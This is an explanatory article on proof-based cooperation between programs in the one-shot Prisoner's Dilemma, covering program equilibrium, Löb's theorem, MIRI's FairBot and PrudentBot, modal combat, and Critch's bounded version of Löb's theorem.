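# Modal agents and bounded Löbian cooperation: proof-based game theory from MIRI's modal combat to open-source games

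## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before acting. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, largely because the programs can cooperate without outside enforcement in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a failure to cooperate. In 2013, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, worked out how programs can do this by proving theorems about each other, and a small literature in logic and game theory has grown from that work.

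The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). In the one-shot version they meet once and never again. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other player defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does (it "dominates"), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

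Some people reject the conclusion that rational players must defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational will reason alike and so choose alike, which leaves only (C, C) and (D, D) as possible outcomes. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Decision theorists dispute whether the players' similarity is enough to support the argument. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) assumes instead that each player has some ability to predict what the other will do, which is a stronger assumption but easier to make precise. One way to give players this ability is to let them read each other's source code.

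### Program equilibrium and the exact copy

Suppose each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and returns C or D, and each player collects the resulting payoff. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the solution concept for this setting. A set of programs, one per player, is a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others' programs stay the same. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs instead of actions.

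Access to the opponent's code makes no difference to programs that ignore it. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium with the usual mutual-defection payoff of 1 each.

A program that looks at its input can do better. CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defecting CliqueBot and gets at most 1. Nobody gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a one-shot game. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper: LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, trace it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, who found it independently. (A program can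 contain a usable description of its own text; programmers call the trick quining.)

Tennenholtz also showed that, in any game, players can reach in program equilibrium every payoff combination that some choice of strategies yields and that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to. Reading source code therefore makes cooperation possible, but doesn't make it fair or even likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1, so the programs could prescribe that one player always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first still has no reason to deviate, because any other program would bring punishment and a payoff of at most 1.

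CliqueBot is fragile because it compares texts. If one of two CliqueBots contains an extra comment, a line which the computer skips when it runs the program, the texts don't match and both programs defect, even though their logic is the same. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on games between programs at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space also causes defection, as does writing "if different, defect, else cooperate" where the other author wrote "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Authors may agree on a text if they can talk beforehand, but they probably can't if they write years apart, for programs that do much more than play this game. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to foresee every program worth cooperating with.

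It seems better for a program to look at what its opponent does than at the exact text of the opponent's code. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program on one's own source code and copy the result. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it never finishes against another program of the same kind, because each program runs the other in an endless loop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) escapes the loop by having the program skip the simulation and cooperate with some small probability. The MIRI group instead replaced simulation with proof.

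### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has a fixed set of axioms and rules, and a machine can check whether a string of symbols is a correct PA proof. Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, and programs can be coded the same way. This turns a claim about what a program returns, or about which statements have proofs, into a claim about numbers.

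For a sentence p, □p ("box p") is the arithmetical statement that p has a proof in PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns against confusing it with PA ⊢ p, which is a claim, made from outside PA, that a proof exists. Since □p is a sentence in PA's own language, it can appear as a line in a PA proof. This lets PA prove things about programs whose behaviour depends on what PA proves.

Now consider the sentence □p → p: if p is provable, then p. Since everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, one would expect PA to prove this for every p. It does not. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves □p → p only in the trivial case where it already proves p:

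> **Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p.

Let p be 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

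The proof of Löb's theorem adapts a paradox. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* starts from the sentence S, "if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose S is provable. Then PA proves both S and that S is provable, so it proves "I am Santa Claus". What is provable is true, so I am Santa Claus. We have therefore shown that if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus, which is S itself. Since we have proved S, S is provable, and so I am Santa Claus.

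The bad step is "what is provable is true", which PA cannot take for the sentence about Santa Claus. For any sentence p where PA *can* take it, the whole argument goes through inside PA and delivers p. In symbols:

1. S ↔ (□S → p), by the choice of S. (Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.)
2. □S → □p. From a proof of S, PA gets a proof of □S → p and a proof of □S, and so a proof of p.
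3. □S → p, from line 2 and the assumption □p → p.
4. S, because line 3 is what S states.
5. □S, because line 4 has just proved S.
6. p, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability, p ↔ □p, is provable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, such a sentence satisfies □p → p, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it, and it is true.

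### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if there is a PA proof that X cooperates with FairBot. If there is none, it defects. Writing FB for FairBot:

FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

FairBot's moves against some opponents are easy to work out. DefectBot never cooperates, and because PA is consistent, there is no proof that it does, so FairBot defects. A proof that CooperateBot cooperates takes only a few lines, so FairBot cooperates. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot defects too.

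FairBot cooperates with itself, even though each program's move depends on a fact about the other, as in the simulation loop. Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, p holds exactly when p is provable, so p is an instance of Henkin's sentence. PA can prove from the code that if p is provable, FairBot cooperates, which is □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves p, and FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

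The loop is not a problem here because one can prove what a program does without running it. The proof can use the program's structure, in this case the rule "cooperate on proof of cooperation", without following the search to its end.

That argument uses the fact that both players are the same program, and one may suspect that this is CliqueBot's trick in disguise. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". Each cooperates on proof that the other does, so PA proves both

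□A → B and □B → A.

Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Chaining the two gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A ∧ B, so both programs cooperate.

This method never compares the programs' texts, so they can be written in different programming languages and contain different comments. They can even use different formal theories. If one FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent, they still cooperate, because the proof they need uses only what the two theories share.

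FairBot is also unexploitable: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, which few mathematicians doubt, the opponent does cooperate. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player who replaces FairBot with another program gets at most 2 if that program cooperates, and 1 if it defects, because the other FairBot then defects too.

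Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection seems just as consistent at first, since if neither finds a proof, neither cooperates and there was nothing to prove. LaVictoire (2013), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, attributes the difference to what the programs search for. A proof that one cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. Defection has no such chain, because FairBot defects when a proof is absent, and PA cannot prove that a proof is absent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA proved that even one sentence has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Although FairBot does defect against DefectBot, PA cannot prove even that.

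The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the good outcome because, as Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, C and D are only labels in the logic. If they are swapped, so that the program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates, two copies will defect by the same theorem. In Filan's interpretation, whoever writes such a program sets up a self-fulfilling prophecy and should choose the right one.

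### Origins

The first proof came from Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), he described two programs that search for a proof that they return the same value and cooperate if they find one. He offered a "tentative proof", based on Löb's theorem, that they would cooperate, and warned that he had been studying the subject for four days. LaVictoire credits this post with introducing FairBot, although FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates rather than a proof that the two actions match. The 2014 papers credit the theorem about FairBot itself to an unpublished draft by Slepnev, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012.

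MIRI then held a workshop on logic, probability and reflection from April 3 to 24, 2013. MIRI (2013) listed twelve participants for the first part, including all six people who went on to write the paper and Andrew Critch, who later returned to the problem. The preprint followed in June, and the version by Barasz and colleagues dates from January 2014.

### What FairBot gets wrong

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think it is misleading to call CooperateBot an "agent", and they compare it to a cold virus. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect friends. The virus "could" mutate and put its host in hospital, but it does not. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. In this sense,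 anything that does not respond to predictions about us, even a rock, is a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. This argument for defecting holds only if one does not care about CooperateBot's welfare. Someone who did would have different payoffs, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. To avoid cooperating with CooperateBot, the 2014 paper proposes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

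FairBot's other defect is that its proof search has no length limit. Against DefectBot, a literal FairBot would check proofs forever and never return D. Tennenholtz's game requires every program to halt, so this FairBot could not enter it. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable. They add that logicians know versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that the results carry over if the limit is large enough.

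That needs an argument, because a program with a limit on proof length cooperates only if the proof fits within it, and every step of Löb's reasoning makes the proof longer. Slepnev's 2010 programs had an extremely large limit. When a reader asked how he knew that the proofs in his argument would stay below it, he had "only a very rough" reason. Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths in 2019.

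## Modal combat and how its matches are computed

Modal combat is the study of matches between modal agents, a class that Barasz and colleagues defined and that includes FairBot. If proofs may be of any length, a quick mechanical procedure determines what any two modal agents do against each other. Showing that FairBot cooperates with itself took an application of Löb's theorem, but with this procedure, each new pair of agents does not need its own argument.

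The general theory is in the paper by Barasz and colleagues. A version with Patrick LaVictoire as first author went to a workshop at the AI conference AAAI-14, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) describes it as essentially a shortened version of the Barasz paper. The workshop paper keeps FairBot and PrudentBot but leaves out most of the theory. LaVictoire also turned a workshop talk into a primer for new researchers, *An Introduction to Löb’s Theorem in MIRI Research*. Its opening, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that so many of the institute's papers cite Löb's 1955 theorem because it shows in a simple form the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

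### Modal agents

A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's actions, both against the agent itself and against certain simpler agents. More exactly, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that PA proves, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) = C ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

The formula may contain "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, but every claim about Z must be inside a □. X therefore can't respond directly to what Z does, only to what PA proves about it.

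The agent's rank keeps the definition from being circular. An agent that refers to no simpler agents has rank 0, and any other agent must have a higher rank than those it refers to. FairBot has rank 0 and the formula □p, where p is "my opponent cooperates with me". CooperateBot, whose formula is always true, and DefectBot, whose formula is always false, also have rank 0.

PrudentBot has rank 1, because it refers to DefectBot. It looks for its first proof, that the opponent cooperates with it, in PA, and for its second, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, in PA+1. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. With ⊥ for 0 = 1, the consistency of PA is ¬□⊥. A PA+1 proof of a sentence amounts to a PA proof of "if PA is consistent, then" that sentence, so PrudentBot's definition needs only the ordinary box:

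PB(Z) = C ↔ □[Z(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [Z(DB) = D]).

If PA proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, then every modal agent takes the same action against both. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

### Why the formulas settle the match

When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what is provable about the other's. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's makes the sentence p, "the first agent cooperates", equivalent to a formula that contains p.

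Such an equation may have no solution, as with "p ↔ not p", or two, as with "p ↔ p". In an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, programs made their actions depend directly on each other's output. Barasz and colleagues point out that in many interesting cases this likewise gives several consistent outcomes, or none.

By the modal fixed point theorem, if p occurs in φ(p) only inside boxes, then p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that does not contain p. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that there is an explicit procedure for finding it. By a companion theorem, PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. For example, p ↔ □p, the equation for FairBot against itself, has the solution "true". Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent.

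The outcome of a match therefore depends only on the two agents' formulas and those of the simpler agents they refer to.

### The evaluation procedure

It's easier to find the solution by filling in a table than by algebra. The table's rows are "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and □s holds at a world if s holds at all lower worlds.

1. At world 0 there are no lower worlds, so every boxed formula is true. Work out both agents' actions from this.
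2. Go up one world. Mark each boxed formula true or false by the rule, and work out the actions again.
3. Stop when no boxed formula has changed since the previous world. The actions in that row are the outcome.

Filling in a row never involves a choice, because each action depends on boxed formulas, whose values depend only on rows already filled in. This informally explains why the solution is unique.

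The worlds are situations that PA cannot rule out. In world 0, PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and in general, in world n, PA+n is the first inconsistent theory in the series. If PA is sound, all of these theories are in fact consistent, so the real situation comes after every numbered world, and the match's actual outcome is the value at which the table settles. PA proves only what holds in every row, and PA+1 proves what holds in every row from world 1 up.

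The table must settle because a boxed formula can change only once. □s becomes false at the first world that has a failure of s below it, and that failure stays below every later world too. If no boxed formula changes between two neighbouring rows, the actions don't change either, and nothing is left to cause a change further up. With ten boxed formulas there can be at most ten changes, so the table settles by world 10. (The count includes the boxes in any side matches, such as the opponent's match against DefectBot.)

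### Three matches

To find out what PrudentBot does against FairBot, one also needs FairBot's action against DefectBot.

| World | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |

At world 0 everything is provable, including "DefectBot cooperates", so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there. From world 1 on, FairBot defects. PrudentBot's second check is a search in PA+1, which excludes world 0, so FairBot's cooperation there doesn't affect the check, and it passes at every world. PrudentBot's decision therefore depends only on its first check, which is the same as FairBot's, so the two agents cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do.

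Against CooperateBot, the first check always passes, and the second decides the match.

| World | Proof that CooperateBot cooperates? | PA+1 proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | C |
| 1 | yes | yes | C |
| 2 | yes | no | D |
| 3 | yes | no | D |

CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot, but the second check still passes at world 1 because the only lower world is world 0, which the check excludes. The check fails at world 2, and PrudentBot defects from there on. Since PrudentBot's action is the same at worlds 0 and 1, stopping when the actions first repeat would give the wrong answer. The computation has to continue until the truth values of the boxed formulas stop changing.

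Now suppose that PrudentBot made its second check in PA instead of PA+1. Here is this weaker version against DefectBot and against itself:

| World | Against DefectBot | Against itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | D |

The second check now includes world 0, where the weaker PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot. The check therefore fails at world 1 and every later world, so the program defects against its own copy in all of them.

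Like FairBot, the weaker PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does. PA+1 can, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. A copy that searches only in PA finds no proof, so it treats the weaker PrudentBot as unsafe.

LaVictoire and colleagues add that the second check could use a much stronger theory, such as PA+10, and that PrudentBot would then cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk. For example, a FairBot that looks for its proof in PA+1 cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2. The ordinary PrudentBot requires defection from world 1 onward, so the two defect against each other. A PrudentBot that made its second check in PA+2 would cooperate with this FairBot.

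The same example shows that a rank-0 agent can be unexploitable and cooperate with itself without being equivalent to FairBot, which *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests may be impossible. The FairBot that searches in PA+1 meets all these conditions, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with the ordinary FairBot.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that computes a match's outcome from the agents' definitions, and the group used it to check the results in the 2014 paper. In 2026, A. M. Berns published ModalAgents, a formalisation of modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call ModalAgents the closest earlier work to their own, but note that it uses unbounded provability and so does not model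 proof lengths.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 agent, meaning one that uses only facts about its own match, both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot does both, so it has to refer to another agent, in this case DefectBot.

Let X be a modal agent of rank 0 with formula φ. CooperateBot (CB) always cooperates, so X(CB) = C is equivalent to φ(true). FairBot (FB) cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FB, so X(FB) = C is equivalent to φ(□[X(FB) = C]).

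Suppose that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must have found a proof that X cooperates with it, so PA proves X(FB) = C. PA then proves □[X(FB) = C], so φ(□[X(FB) = C]) is equivalent to φ(true), and X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Once FairBot's cooperation is provable, a rank-0 agent cannot distinguish it from CooperateBot's. The two bots differ only in how they treat other agents.

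### Is there a best modal agent?

Arbital's *Modal combat* lists three things one might want from an ideal agent: it is never exploited, it achieves mutual cooperation wherever possible, and it exploits its opponent wherever possible. No agent does all three. Among arbitrary programs, this is because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Modal agents can't single out X this way, since they can't respond to the wording of code, but Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to an ideal modal agent.

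TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but not with any unexploitable agent, since an unexploitable agent never cooperates with DefectBot. More generally, whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Therefore, no agent does at least as well as every other agent against all opponents.

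JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so no modal agent can treat the two differently, and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. A standard based only on modal opponents would rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, although only FairBot is safe against all programs.

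WaitFairBot shows that a modal agent which defects against DefectBot cannot cooperate with everyone who is willing to cooperate. There is one WaitFairBot for each number K. It cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. It differs from a FairBot that uses PA+K only in requiring consistency. PA+K is in fact consistent, but the requirement makes WaitFairBot defect against everybody at worlds 0 to K. Barasz and colleagues left out their proof of the result because it had grown too long, but the table shows the main idea. Up to world K, an agent that defects against DefectBot has the same evidence about WaitFairBot as about DefectBot. If K is large enough, the agent has settled on defection by then, so it defects at world K. WaitFairBot's search at world K+1 then fails, and so does every later one. An agent that takes longer to settle can cooperate with WaitFairBot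 for a given K, but not when K is large enough.

Barasz and colleagues still think that PrudentBot is "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some opponents, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, don't respond to predictions, and others, like FairBot and PrudentBot, respond sensibly. A TrollBot or a JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They admit they don't know how to formalize this argument.

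Their argument seems right about TrollBot but is weaker as a defence of exploiting CooperateBot. Arbital says that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, which is not strictly true. Take an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and this agent both cooperate and get 2 each. PrudentBot and this agent both defect and get 1 each, so PrudentBot does worse because it defects against CooperateBot. Such an opponent isn't obviously unnatural. PrudentBot itself bases its action on how its opponent treats a third party, and people often judge others by how they treat those who can't retaliate. The comparison with a cold virus is a good argument that nobody owes CooperateBot anything in return, but it doesn't show that exploiting CooperateBot has no downside when every later opponent can read the exploiter's code.

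### Other games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is easy in one respect, because the two players have one obvious outcome to aim at. Barasz and colleagues observe that in games with several good outcomes, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem that the theory does not show how to solve.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definitions to any finite game. If one player submits FairBot and the other submits PrudentBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players cannot gain by switching agents, either alone or together. Not every game has an equilibrium like this.

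In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Every modal agent's action eventually stops changing as one goes up the worlds, so an opponent can wait until then and play whatever beats it. A single modal agent can do this against any finite set of opponents. Choosing an agent at random doesn't help much, because some finite set of agents contains nearly all of the probability. Each player can therefore win almost every time against any fixed strategy of the other, so there is no equilibrium. The problem disappears if the agents themselves can randomise their moves.

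A harder example changes the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0, while mutual cooperation still gives each player 2. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, but the players would do much better by taking turns being exploited, which would give them an average of 5 each. Modal agents can arrange this without communication. Each player picks one of two agents at random, and the four agents are built so that the pair of choices works like a shared coin toss that decides who exploits whom.

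With only these four agents, a player could gain by switching to an agent like DefectBot. The post fixes this with an infinite series of agents, each of which also tests its opponent's behaviour against earlier agents in the series. It also proves that any equilibrium in which a player averages more than 2 needs agents of arbitrarily high rank, at least if the agents don't randomise their own moves.

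The author had hoped to learn whether modal combat is a good general model of coordination or works only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and wasn't sure how to interpret this result. We don't yet know whether, when agents can randomise, every game has an equilibrium that the players could not all improve on. The author thinks it plausible that every game does, but that some games require agents of unlimited rank to reach one.

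A commenter under the post praised the work but doubted that it was worth developing further, calling modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with the study of decision theory through logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A commenter under Arbital's article argued similarly that provability logic is more restrictive than logical inductors, and that the evidence suggests there is no deeply useful notion of a best modal agent. That commenter still valued modal combat for illustrating a few basic ideas in decision theory, but no longer considered it essential to MIRI's research.

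## Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

With a proof budget of k, FairBot checks only strings of up to k symbols, and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. This program always halts, so it can play Tennenholtz's game. Later papers call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch (2016) asked what it does against itself.

Intuitively, both copies should defect. To cooperate, the program needs a proof of at most k symbols about a program that itself searches all proofs of up to k symbols. It seems such a proof would have to describe that whole search, which can't fit into k symbols. The search would then find no proof, and both copies would defect by default.

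The copies defect when k is small, since ten symbols, for example, aren't enough to state that the opponent cooperates, but they cooperate when k is large. As with the unbounded FairBot, the proof relies only on the rule "cooperate on proof of cooperation". This rule gets only slightly longer as k grows, because writing the number k takes about log k symbols. One billion, for example, has ten digits.

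Critch wrote in his blog post about the result, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that several people had told him they expected this. But he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and suspected that nobody had written one up because the claim was false. The logician Pavel Pudlák had earlier studied the length of proof a theory needs to show that it has no short contradiction. Critch could almost have cited that work, but it didn't cover statements that mention the limit on their own proofs, as "FairBot with budget k cooperates" does.

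### The theorem

Write □ₙ p for "p has a proof of at most n symbols".

> **Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose PA proves that, for all k, □ₙ p(k) → p(k), where n = f(k). Then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

The theorem is "parametric" because its assumption and its conclusion are each a single theorem of PA that covers all k. A proof of such a theorem has a fixed length, and substituting a particular k adds only about log k symbols. Applying the ordinary Löb's theorem to each k separately would not limit the length of the proofs, so the proof for k = 10,000 might need far more than 10,000 symbols.

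How fast f must grow depends on the proof expansion function, e. If a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, PA can prove that this proof exists. The second proof is usually longer, and e(ℓ) is an upper limit on its length. PA must also be able to prove that this bound holds. The theorem then requires f(k) to outgrow e(c log k) for every constant c. If e is a polynomial, f(k) = k is enough, because k eventually exceeds any power of log k. Critch assumed that the proof system checks proofs efficiently, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a degree-16 polynomial bound for a concrete system.

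### The proof

The proof follows Löb's, but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than any multiple of log k, but slowly enough that e(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The condition on f ensures that such a g exists. Let m = g(k) and n = f(k).

1. ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘ ψ(k) → p(k)), for all k. The sentence ψ(k) amounts to "if I have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Gödel's diagonal lemma provides it.
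2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols. Adding line 1 for this k costs about log k symbols and turns it into a proof of □ₘ ψ(k) → p(k).
3. PA can also check the supposed proof, which gives a proof of □ₘ ψ(k) in at most e(m) symbols. Together with line 2, this yields a proof of p(k) whose length is roughly m + e(m) + log k. For large k this is less than n, because g grows slowly enough. Therefore □ₘ ψ(k) → □ₙ p(k).
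4. □ₘ ψ(k) → p(k), from line 3 and the theorem's assumption.
5. ψ(k), because line 4 is what ψ(k) states.
6. Lines 1 to 5 are one proof, with some fixed number N of symbols, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. For a particular k, it becomes a proof of about N + c log k symbols, for some constant c. Because g grows faster than log k, this is less than m for large k. Therefore □ₘ ψ(k).
7. p(k), from lines 4 and 6.

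For FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its own copy", and let f(k) = k. PA can prove from the code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it and cooperates, which is □ₖ p(k) → p(k) for all k. By the theorem, PA proves p(k) for every k above some k̂. These proofs differ only in the value of k, so each needs only a fixed number of symbols plus a multiple of log k. For large k, the proof fits within the budget, so both copies find it and cooperate.

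### Different code and different budgets

Two FairBots with different budgets face another difficulty. A proof about an opponent has to include the opponent's code, which contains its budget. If one program has a budget of a million and the other's budget is a number with two million digits, no proof within the first program's limit can include the second program's code.

Critch therefore lets the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. For an increasing function G, an agent with budget k is G-fair if PA proves that, for every k and every opponent X, the agent cooperates with X whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(length of X) symbols that X cooperates with the agent. If, for every constant c, e(c log k) eventually stays below k and G(ℓ) outgrows e(cℓ), then any two G-fair agents cooperate whenever both budgets are above some threshold.

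The argument is the same as for two unbounded FairBots with different source code, except that the proof has to fit within both agents' limits. With budgets a and b, the proof's length depends on log a + log b, since it has to include both numbers. The first agent's budget a leaves room for the part that depends on a. The opponent's code is at least log b symbols long, so the allowance G leaves room for the part that depends on b. The agents don't need equal budgets or similar code.

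G-fairness requires an agent to cooperate under certain conditions but never requires it to defect, so CooperateBot is G-fair even though DefectBot exploits it. A FairBot with the larger allowance is both G-fair and unexploitable. The theorem doesn't cover PrudentBot, which is not G-fair because it also requires a proof about DefectBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call bounded versions of modal agents a highly promising line of investigation, but say it is unclear whether existing logic is enough to establish them all.

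The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work three years after the preprint, as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019). This version gives the bounded theorem and the cooperation theorem equal standing. Its abstract also emphasises that the agents are unexploitable, whereas the preprint's abstract stressed that earlier cooperative equilibria relied on fragile tests of whether two programs are equal. The preprint allows any expansion function that f outgrows, while the published theorem, as Duclaux and colleagues describe it, assumes that the resources needed to check a proof are proportional to its length.

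### Is the threshold an ordinary number?

While the paper was still a preprint, Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true but objected to its application to the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). An agent that reasons in PA can't tell whether it is working in such a model, so Stevens argued that k̂ might be one of the extra numbers. Every budget anyone could run would then be too small, and the FairBots would never find their proof.

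The soundness of PA does answer this. Even if PA had proved only that some suitable k̂ exists, that statement would be true of the ordinary numbers, so an ordinary k̂ would exist. But the theorem asserts the existence of k̂ from outside PA, and its proof identifies k̂ as the point after which N + c log k stays below g(k) and the length in line 3 stays below f(k). N and c describe a proof that one could write down, so k̂ is an ordinary number. FairBot also checks finite strings one after another rather than working in a model, and once k is large enough, one of those strings is the proof.

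The theorem guarantees cooperation only for "large k", and that threshold may be very high. Suppose e(ℓ) were exactly ℓ¹⁶, in line with the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved. Because g(k) must exceed log k, the argument needs at least (log k)¹⁶ to be less than k. With logarithms to base 2, that holds only once k is above about 2¹⁰⁸, or more than 10³² symbols. A guarantee that starts there would be of no practical use. This doesn't show that FairBots with smaller budgets defect, since the true e(ℓ) may be far below the bound.

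### The cost of searching

Even when the limit on proof length is modest, a program that tries every string has a problem, because the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Even a two-symbol alphabet gives more strings of length 300 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

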